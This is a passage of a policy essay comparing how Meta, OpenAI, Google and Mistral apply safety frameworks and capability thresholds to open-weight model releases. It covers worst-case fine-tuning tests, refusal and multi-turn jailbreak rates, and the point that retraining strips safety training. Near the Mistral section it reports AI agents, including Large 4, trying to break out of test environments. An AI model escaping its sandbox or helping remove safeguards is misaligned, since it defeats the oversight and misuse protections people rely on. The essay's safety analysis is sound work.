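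Llama 4 was some way behind the leading models. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 18 points and Scout 13 at launch on its index of general ability, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. A year later, Muse Spark scored 52 and came close to the leading models. Meta could release models as weak as Llama 4 openly and follow its framework without giving anything up, so the release is poor evidence of what the company would have done with a more dangerous model.

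### The turn to a closed flagship

Meta's approach began to change within months, for reasons that had little to do with biological weapons. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) described the loss of Meta's open-weight lead to DeepSeek as "the real wake-up call". Free weights bring a company the most attention when they are the best available, and Meta's weights no longer were the best.

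In June 2025, Meta paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The reorganisation followed allegations that the training data for Llama 4 contained answers to benchmark questions, which would have inflated the model's scores.

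By December, journalists were reporting that Meta planned to keep its next generation of models closed. Mawyer cites these reports in *Open-Source AGI Fantasy Is Ending. Meta Just Proved It* and interprets the change as a sign that companies now recognise the danger of open release. He cites no statement by Meta to support this interpretation, and he campaigns against open release of the most powerful systems.

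Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. People could use it on Meta's website and in the Meta AI app, and selected customers could try an API, but nobody could download it. The Decoder called it Meta's first AI model without open weights and attributed the change to Meta's need to start recouping its enormous spending on computing and staff. *Life After Llama* notes that developers who had built their products on Llama were worried.

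Meta did not present the change as permanent. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Wang spoke of plans to open later versions and that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family.

### The second framework

On the same day, Meta replaced its framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and says it applies to open, API and closed releases. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the three levels but changes how a model reaches them and what happens when it does.

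| Level | When a model reached it in 2025 | Result in 2025 | When a model reaches it in 2026 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | It gives no significant help towards a threat scenario | Release | It could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy |
| High | It gives significant help but does not enable a scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
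| Critical | It would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent this in the planned release | Stop development | Continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or its deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent this | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable; deploy only with sufficient safeguards |

The thresholds became easier to cross. "Substantially contribute" is a much lower standard than "uniquely enable", since several models can contribute to the same attack. In the cyber scenario, the model now has to defeat only the protection typical of that kind of target, rather than the best protection. Meta also added a third area of risk, loss of control, which covers models that people can no longer properly test before release or monitor afterwards.

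Meta made a less visible change to the baseline. An outcome is still "net new" only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools, but Meta now adds "without access to general-purpose AI". For the cyber scenarios, Meta similarly compares a model with what would be possible if frontier AI did not exist. For chemical and biological risks, it uses fixed standards where it can, such as the performance of experts. Other companies' releases therefore no longer make Meta's models look safer. In the invented example, the new model's contribution is now 28 points rather than 3.

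Meta weakened its promised responses, replacing "stop development" with "develop with mitigations", and the Future of Life Institute counts it among the companies that have weakened a pledge to pause. The change for high-risk models is smaller than the labels suggest, because in 2025 Meta already planned to reduce such a model's risk to moderate, and its rules allowed the release of moderate-risk models. Still, readers would have expected Meta to keep a high-risk model in the laboratory under the first version, but to release it with safeguards under the second.

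### The same thresholds, a harder test

Under the 2026 framework, Meta tests open-weight models against a stronger attacker rather than setting the lower thresholds that Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend. For a hosted release, Meta assumes the attacker has access to the API and uses the best known ways of getting around safeguards. For an open release, it assumes the attacker can also retrain the model. Meta commits to training a copy in the dangerous subject before publishing the weights, to estimate the most that a modified version could do.

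In its cyber tests, for example, Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, each with one target and few defences. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category when allowed ten attempts, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for that form of release and does not proceed until it has run harder tests. The high rating becomes final if, for instance, the model carries out an attack on a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

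For open-weight releases, Meta repeats the assessment after retraining the model. Suppose a model solves 65% of the puzzles before retraining and 80% after. The hosted version would pass immediately, while the open version would need further tests, so the same model's rating depends on how it is released.

The safeguard tests differ in the same way. Meta's example standard for biology requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when attackers use typical methods to get around its training. Meta may raise these thresholds where the form of release increases the risk. A hosted model can reach them with help from filters, which an open-weight model cannot rely on.

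Under Meta's own rules, an open-weight model above the high threshold can pass only if its safeguards survive retraining, which is the third step of the cost argument.

Meta also promised a preparedness report for every frontier release, giving the risk ratings, the test results and the reasons for the decision. If it later publishes the weights of a model it had kept closed, it must update the report promptly.

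### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

The first of these reports, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April 2026, almost three weeks after the launch. Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk high before safeguards, and moderate or lower with safeguards in place. It rated cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower.

Meta gave Muse Spark a high rating because the model did well enough on tests of scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and the steps that usually hold attackers back that Meta could not rule out a material contribution to one of its scenarios. The rating does not mean that Meta showed the model could help someone build a weapon. Treating uncertainty this way is sensible in a test of catastrophic risk, but it means that a cautious company will reach "high" some time before it has proof of danger.

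Meta then added three kinds of safeguard: refusal of dangerous requests, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour. Muse Spark refused 98% of the BioTIER requests, above Meta's minimum of 80%. The refusal rate was 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These refusal figures cover the deployed system, including any safeguards around the model, so they don't show how often the weights alone would refuse. Elsewhere in the report, Meta acknowledges weaknesses against attackers who persist over several turns of conversation. In a multi-turn test of general harmful requests, attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

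Meta therefore limited its conclusion to its own product, finding the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI". Detection and long-term monitoring work there because Meta hosts the model. In its launch post, Meta credits the refusals to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. Releasing the weights would preserve the effects of the first two but would not include the guardrails.

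To release the weights openly, Meta would have had to show that filtering and safety training alone kept the risk at moderate or lower, even after someone had tried to undo them. The limited clearance does not mean that Muse Spark would have failed this test. It leaves open whether Meta tried the test, expected the model to fail it or had no plan to publish the weights.

One set of results suggests that the new baseline mattered. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the steps where attackers usually fail. Higher scores mean greater dangerous ability.

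| Area tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did better than Muse Spark on biological threats, equally well on carrying out an operation, and worse on chemical threats. The 2025 framework included existing AI models in the comparison, so Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little in biology and perhaps not enough in chemistry to count as significant. It could not have claimed that any attack would be impossible without its model. The 2025 rules might therefore have allowed Meta to publish the weights of Muse Spark, which the 2026 rules restricted. A full assessment would consider more than a few scores from one company's tests, but the rating still depended on a definition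 that Meta had just rewritten.

### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

Muse Spark stayed closed for about six months. In August 2026, Meta released the smaller Muse Glimmer with open weights and promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg published an essay on AI policy at the same time.

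Glimmer is weak evidence about thresholds for the same reason as Llama 4. Meta's framework and its promise of a preparedness report both apply to frontier models. Meta can release the weights of a small enough model without having to decide whether the model's safeguards would survive. Muse Spark 1.2 was a harder case because it descended from a model that Meta had rated high before safeguards.

Meta released the weights on 15 October, about nine weeks after the promise, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the promised model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and uses 42 billion of them at a time. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, where Meta cannot monitor it.

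According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because others can modify open weights and run them independently. The company said the model had met release criteria drawn from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April framework has a different title, so this may be a new document or a new name for the old one.

This finding that the model passed lacks the detail an outsider would need to judge it. The most important missing facts are the chemical and biological rating before safeguards, and how much of the extra training survived when Meta's own testers tried to remove it. Other developers' safety training has usually not survived such attempts for long. PyTorch also announced tools for retraining Muse Spark Open, which are useful to ordinary developers but also to anyone who wants to weaken its refusals.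 The missing evidence would belong in an updated preparedness report of the kind Meta promised in April.

Muse Spark 1.2 could have passed under the April rules because Meta filtered the training data well enough that retraining could not easily restore the dangerous knowledge, or because Meta tested the model more thoroughly and found that the earlier high rating was too cautious. Alternatively, the October framework might contain easier criteria. Either of the first two explanations would show that an open-weight developer can meet strict thresholds, while the third would show that Meta needed to relax them.

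When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, it had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps on its own servers. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Muse Spark Open was also not clearly ahead of other open models. In Meta's own tests, it scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark, compared with 85 for the Chinese model Kimi K3, though it did better at choosing and using tools (Arab48, 2026, *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي*).

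### Did the threshold close Muse Spark?

Meta may have withheld Muse Spark's weights in April because it tested the model and found it too dangerous for open release. Or it may have already decided on a hosted flagship for business reasons, and the safety rating was a further justification.

The documents support the safety explanation. Meta's rating, safeguards and limited clearance are all consistent with a model that it could control only on its own servers. The December reports of a closed model, four months earlier, don't rule this out, because developers test models during training and a company that expects to cross a threshold can plan around it. In October, Wang named security as one of two reasons for keeping the best models closed.

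But business reasons explain the timing better. The turn to closed release began with a rival's success, a disappointing Llama 4 and a very expensive hiring campaign, and reports of a closed model were circulating before Meta published either the new thresholds or the rating. Meta also had less to lose from hosting its model than most open-weight developers would, because it could put Muse Spark straight into an app of its own and did not need free downloads to find users.

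The terms of the October release also fit a commercial strategy. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The restriction protects Meta from cloud companies that would compete with its own service. It does little against misuse, since a licence won't stop someone who wants to build a weapon. At most, Meta could use its agreements with the larger hosting companies to require monitoring.

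Opening the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after Muse Wonder had arrived is consistent with both a commercial and a safety explanation. An older model has less commercial value, so Meta loses little by giving it away. It also adds less risk, because other companies' open models have had time to catch up. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case where they lead to different decisions, such as a flagship that passes every safety test for open release but stays closed, or an older model that Meta wants to give away but withholds because it fails those tests.

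On present evidence, Meta more likely closed Muse Spark for commercial reasons, and the threshold affected the conditions for opening it again. Meta thought extra safety training was necessary before publishing the weights, and it may have taken longer than planned to do so. That effect is much smaller than a permanent ban on release.

Open release did not stop Meta from publishing a safety framework. The company published its first one on time as an open-weight developer, replaced it when it closed its flagship model, and had one in place when it released large open weights again. Meta's case is weaker evidence about small companies, which may lack its lawyers, safety researchers and hosted business.

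Open release may still have influenced what Meta was willing to promise. Its thresholds were relative and hard to cross while its flagship model was open, and became broader when its flagship was closed. This fits the prediction that a company will accept firmer commitments for models it hosts, but Meta's commitments to halt development became weaker over the same period. New laws could also explain much of the rewriting. The 2026 framework adds a confidential channel for employees to report dangers, protection against retaliation and risk summaries for the authorities, which have little to do with whether Meta publishes weights.

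The text of the framework that Meta applied in October would be better evidence than either earlier document. If it still measures risk against a world without AI and requires safeguards that survive retraining, Meta has accepted strict thresholds for a large open model. If it goes back to measuring risk against existing AI models, Meta has changed its thresholds twice, each time in the direction that suited its release plans.

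## OpenAI: a hosted-model company tests weights before releasing them

Meta now promises to retrain a copy of a model towards misuse before it publishes the weights. OpenAI had already done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, and it published its method and results. OpenAI sells hosted access to its best models, and the gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It already had a framework with firm thresholds, so gpt-oss is an example of a company applying such a framework to weights it cannot take back.

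### A postponed release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the open-weight release in March 2025. In July the company postponed it indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The models came out on 5 August, at most five weeks later. Altman described the release as the result of "billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025).

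According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

### How the test worked

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer trains its own model towards misuse before release to find out how dangerous a modified copy could become. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates apply only to the released version, while a determined attacker would use a modified one.

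OpenAI asked three questions about gpt-oss-120b:

1. Does the model reach the "High" threshold of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's safety framework) in the form OpenAI plans to release?
2. Could an attacker train it to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
3. Would its release significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology?

The answer to the first question was no. OpenAI did no further testing in the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because it judged the model so far from High there that a little extra training would not bring it to that level.

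To answer the second question, OpenAI imagined a technically skilled attacker with good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI then did what such an attacker might do, using its own best training methods to make one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It did not release either copy.

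A test with a skilled attacker is relevant to the High threshold for biology, even though that threshold is about novices, because novices could use a copy of the model that a more skilled group had modified and shared.

OpenAI compared the retrained copies with human experts, with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. It had already rated o3 below High. If a retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could conclude that gpt-oss was below High too, provided the o3 rating was correct.

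### What OpenAI found

The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts; level with rival open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong individual; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two; about level with o3 |
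| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3; above rival open models |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | About three points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | Solved none without help; nor did o3 |

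The retrained model had extensive knowledge of biology but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That skill may be harder to replace than the knowledge for someone trying to make a weapon in a laboratory.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on the know-how questions. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while o3 comes first in the model card. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, and a gap this small is weak evidence about danger either way.

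Training the model on hacking puzzles barely improved its hacking. It mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system probably couldn't. These results are from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

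OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after retraining.

In the terms of the worked example above, gpt-oss passed because its raw risk was low, not because its safeguards held. Retraining brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of general ability, so its safeguards had almost no durability against this attacker. OpenAI had also removed hazardous biological material from the training data, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the same reduction. OpenAI therefore showed that a company can check open weights against a firm threshold, but not that it could publish the weights of a model above one.

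OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent as a hosted service in July 2025 and was treating it as High in biology at the time. Reaching that threshold meant adding safeguards to the hosted product, whereas OpenAI had to show that nobody could get gpt-oss to reach it. These two cases, from the same company in the same month, show the difference in burden described in the cost argument.

### The outside reviewers

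OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws, to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the test's designers.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. Several changes made the test harder to pass by accident. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and built a new test from procedures that were not on the internet, so models could not have memorised the answers.

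OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model more elaborate supporting software in every test, which might have raised its scores. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain. Another was to drop the test on published laboratory procedures because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that removing it would leave a large gap. Keeping it mattered to the outcome because this was one of the tests on which gpt-oss fell short of experts.

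This was more outside scrutiny than Meta has described for Muse Spark Open, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, set the terms, and asked them about the method rather than whether to release the model. A company can correct its test in response to such a review and still make the release decision alone.

### Two reasons to release

OpenAI gave two reasons for going ahead with the release. The first was that the retrained model stayed below High, an absolute threshold. The second was that the release would add little to the dangerous abilities of the open-weight models already available, a judgement about marginal risk.

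Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. On most of their biology tests, some rival open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, but on unpublished laboratory procedures both the original and the retrained gpt-oss were clearly ahead. The comparison probably exaggerated the added capability, because OpenAI had not retrained the rival models for misuse or given them the same tools.

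OpenAI used the comparison with rivals as an extra test. A model can be below High and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download, and OpenAI wanted to rule that out too. Marginal risk makes a framework stricter when it is tested in addition to the High threshold.

But a rival's release can make the test easier to pass at any time, and this happened while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the retrained model. Then other companies released better models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and, because of them, concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, though gpt-oss had not become any safer.

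The same comparison would permit far more today. Kimi K3 and the latest GLM models are much stronger than the open models of mid-2025, so OpenAI could release a model much more dangerous than gpt-oss that still adds little to the risk from existing open models. The absolute threshold becomes more restrictive in practice, because it stays fixed while each generation of models comes closer to it.

In August 2025 the absolute threshold and the comparison with rivals' models both favoured release, so OpenAI did not have to decide which one counts when they conflict. They would conflict if a model reached High after retraining but rivals had already published something similar. OpenAI would then have to either withhold the weights and lose users to those rivals, or release them and accept that its threshold no longer limits open releases. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases,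 each a small step, could bring open models to High or beyond, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### What the test cannot show

OpenAI tested a model it could release without giving away its strongest ones. On general benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller hosted models, while the stronger o3 and ChatGPT agent stayed on OpenAI's servers. If gpt-oss-120b had failed the test, OpenAI would have lost a secondary product, much as Meta would have with Muse Glimmer. A company whose flagship model is open would risk its main product each time it ran such a test, so OpenAI's willingness to run one is weak evidence of how that company would behave.

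There is little sign that OpenAI has extended the practice to its strongest models. None of the releases it lists from 22 September to 4 November 2026, which include a series of GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, is open-weight.

A harder problem is that OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but people can keep modifying the weights for as long as copies exist. Better training methods, better supporting software, or data written by stronger models could all draw more capability from the same weights. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model even in 2025, because their training data was small and incomplete, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try to teach the model the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. If a later test shows that releasing open weights was a mistake, the developer cannot undo the release.

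The retrained gpt-oss was judged to be below the absolute threshold partly because experts beat it on laboratory problems. That evidence will disappear as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out that models have reached its next threshold.

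A company that hosts its models can respond to this uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution, as Meta did with Muse Spark. For open-weight developers, a threshold may become more burdensome even if their models never cross it, because it will be harder to prove that the models haven't.

Zhang recommends that developers at least describe the attacker before they begin testing, including the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial for a similar reason, to keep themselves from adjusting the question to suit the result. OpenAI did describe its attacker, and after the review it clarified its assumptions about attackers with fewer resources, so readers can see what the result covers. The result does not cover a government with hundreds of millions of dollars, although such a government could probably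 train its own model.

### Google and Gemma

Google also keeps its flagship Gemini models on its own servers and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. It has a safety framework too, but has published much less evidence about how it applies it to open weights.

Google openly used marginal risk to justify releasing two generations of Gemma. *Gemma 2* (2024) argued that the release would have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeated the argument in almost the same words. The argument was probably correct for both models, but it would apply to any open model that is not the best available, however capable the best one becomes.

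Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under a permissive licence, in competition with Chinese models such as Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, as VentureBeat reported. The largest version has 31 billion parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety tests on content such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Google ran them without outside filters, which is the right condition for testing an open model, and found few violations. The account of these tests mentions the company's framework in one sentence, which states that Google upheld its commitments. It gives no results for the framework's capability thresholds and describes no test of a copy retrained for misuse.

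Google reports on Gemini in more detail. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports evaluations in four areas of severe risk and finds that the model had not reached any of Google's critical levels. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a separate report on its safety framework. The report's topics include how far the model could reduce the cost of a major cyberattack.

This difference is reasonable as long as the company's strongest model is below a threshold, because a much weaker model from the same company is very likely below it too, and a second full evaluation would be wasteful. OpenAI used o3 in a similar way. Once the strongest model crosses a threshold, nobody can infer the smaller model's level without testing it. The defence is also weaker for open weights, since someone could retrain a small model in one dangerous subject until it outperformed a larger general model in that subject.

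Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) allows Google to release a model's weights even if the model is above a threshold. The framework defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so they don't depend on what other models can do. But when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The framework also recommends a level of protection against weight theft, but Google may set that recommendation aside if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

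This exception covers only the protection of the weights, so the remaining risk must still be acceptable. But a company with these clauses can publish a framework and an open model with little fear that one will block the other. For models behind the frontier, Google says only that it "may" check whether a full assessment is necessary.

OpenAI and Google both had safety frameworks when they released open weights, so neither case suggests that such frameworks are incompatible with open-weight release. Testing and delay were a real burden for OpenAI. Google's published evidence for Gemma suggests that its burden was much smaller, partly because it used flexible wording.

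### What a smaller company would need

Few open-weight developers could copy OpenAI's test in full. Five people wrote the paper and thanked about thirty colleagues for work or advice. The staff included specialists in model training, cybersecurity and biological risk, and OpenAI could reuse training systems it had built for its commercial products.

Much of the biological data was not for sale, so scientists with doctorates wrote out more than a hundred procedures from their own laboratory work. OpenAI kept 52 of these for a test, which twelve experts took to provide a human score. Another 19 experts did the same for a test based on published procedures. To train the hacking copy of the model, OpenAI assembled 264 challenges.

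The attacker in the test could spend a million dollars or more on computing, so a company imitating that attacker would need a similar budget. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about four million dollars at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. A thorough test could therefore cost a large fraction of the training run. A smaller company would also lack OpenAI's most useful point of comparison, an unpublished version of o3 that does not refuse requests.

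A smaller company could avoid some of this by hiring SecureBio or a similar organisation, using public tests, and putting less effort into retraining a copy if its model is far below the frontier. OpenAI has already published the outline of a method. But less extensive tests support weaker conclusions, which is a problem especially for companies whose flagship models are both strong and open.

A company can publish a strict framework before it has paid these costs of carrying it out. It could state its thresholds, say which early results would trigger a worst-case fine-tuning test, and promise to withhold the weights until someone has run it. If the company's models are still well below the thresholds, that takes some staff time and legal advice. The expense of testing could explain why a small open-weight developer writes a modest framework, but it is a poor reason for having none.

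## Mistral: a promise to publish, no framework, and European law

Mistral is a French developer that sells hosted access to its models and also publishes the weights of its largest ones. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind, and his co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta. Under the cost argument, a safety framework should be a fairly small burden for Mistral, because it could host a model whose weights it had to withhold. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and later signed a European code that requires one for the most powerful models, but there is still no public sign of one.

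### The record since Seoul

Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still asking it for a framework in July 2026.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which gave Mistral a new reason to publish the safety framework it had promised. But press reports on its biggest release, at the end of October, mention no framework. Mistral could have posted one on its website without METR or journalists noticing, though it would probably have announced that it had kept its promise.

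Mistral's other documents contain little that could stand in for a framework. Microsoft's *Mistral Large 24.11*, a catalogue page for a model from November 2024, has entries for safety techniques, safety evaluations and known limitations, but Microsoft notes beside each that the provider has not supplied the information. Mistral may have run tests without passing on the results, but a customer could not have learned about them from that page.

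A year later, Mistral did list known limitations for its next flagship, Large 3. The model was weaker than specialised models at strict reasoning and at interpreting images, and its size made it hard to run efficiently. All of these limitations concern performance rather than misuse.

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on disclosure, gives the company zero points for its disclosure of the public datasets and web crawling behind its training data. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether Mistral filters dangerous material out of that data, which is the safeguard most likely to survive if someone modifies the model.

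### Who is responsible after a download

Mistral has been clearer about what it expects from deployers, the businesses that run its models in their own products. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the model card for Medium 3.5, an open-weight model from 2026, in *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*. The entry paraphrases the card as giving deployers the main responsibility for safety controls suited to their own use, and adds that Mistral sets no minimum standard for those controls.

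Mistral repeated the warning with its current flagship, Large 4. Its API safeguards do not carry over to copies that customers host, so those customers have to build their own, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

This division of labour is reasonable for ordinary risks. A bank knows better than Mistral what its customer-service bot should refuse to discuss. But the division fails for the severe risks that frameworks cover, because someone who downloads a model to plan an attack is also its deployer and will not add controls against himself. Only the developer can guard against that person, and it must do so before it publishes the weights.

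Mistral does give deployers a filtering tool called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model released in 2026 that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The Next Web reports that Mistral claims the model performs as well as models seven times its size. Deployers can run it next to a larger model and block whatever breaks the rules. This replaces some of the filtering that customers lose when they leave the API, but only for those who switch it on.

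### What Mistral's leaders have said

Mensch dismissed talk of superhuman AI before his company signed anything in Seoul. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the New York Times in spring 2024, according to Al-Sibai's *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Mensch said he was an atheist and did not believe in AGI either. At the time, Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in Mistral, was lobbying the European Union to loosen its AI rules.

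In February 2026, Mensch went further and called extreme risks from AI "science fiction". The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that he accused the American executives who warn about these risks of creating a calculated distraction. He argued that the real danger is a few companies shaping how people think and vote.

He repeated the charge after the American companies warned the UN Security Council that September. In Developpez's *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*, he calls the American safety debate "cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". AI agents had recently broken out of their test environments at several companies, and Mensch wanted developers to build better systems for containing and monitoring them. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre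 Stock, told Reuters that Large 4 had also tried to get beyond its test environment, but that Mistral had expected this and prevented it.

In October, Mensch said the main risk was concentration, with two or three companies controlling a technology that drives much of the world's growth. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) also quotes his answer to fears about loss of control: "Artificial intelligence is still software." He said it runs on physical machines that their operators can switch off.

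That answer is fair for a model on Mistral's own servers, but not for downloaded copies. Stock acknowledged this three weeks later, when Mistral published the weights of Large 4. "It's impossible to contain access," he said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He presented this mainly as a benefit, because nobody can cut users off, and said he would not be comfortable in a world without open weights.

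Mensch's scepticism is mostly about machines that escape human control, but he takes hacking seriously. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can find software vulnerabilities and orchestrate attacks. He also claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had limited Mythos to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Mensch may have exaggerated to promote his products. But if he was right, Mistral already had models with an ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to everyone, and it had no published rule for deciding what to do with them.

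### The release of Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October.

Mistral's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. The company's strongest claims are about cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then repairing real vulnerabilities in open-source software. It also solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from hacking competitions.

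Part of that lead comes from other companies' caution. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the vulnerability test because they refuse to do it. Mistral regards such refusals as a defect, because defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a company that loses access to its AI model in the middle of an attack is worse off than before. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly get around the refusals of closed models anyway. The argument is strongest for security teams whose identity a provider could check. It is weaker as a case for giving everyone the weights, because a provider can instead relax its refusals for vetted customers, as Mistral did during the preview.

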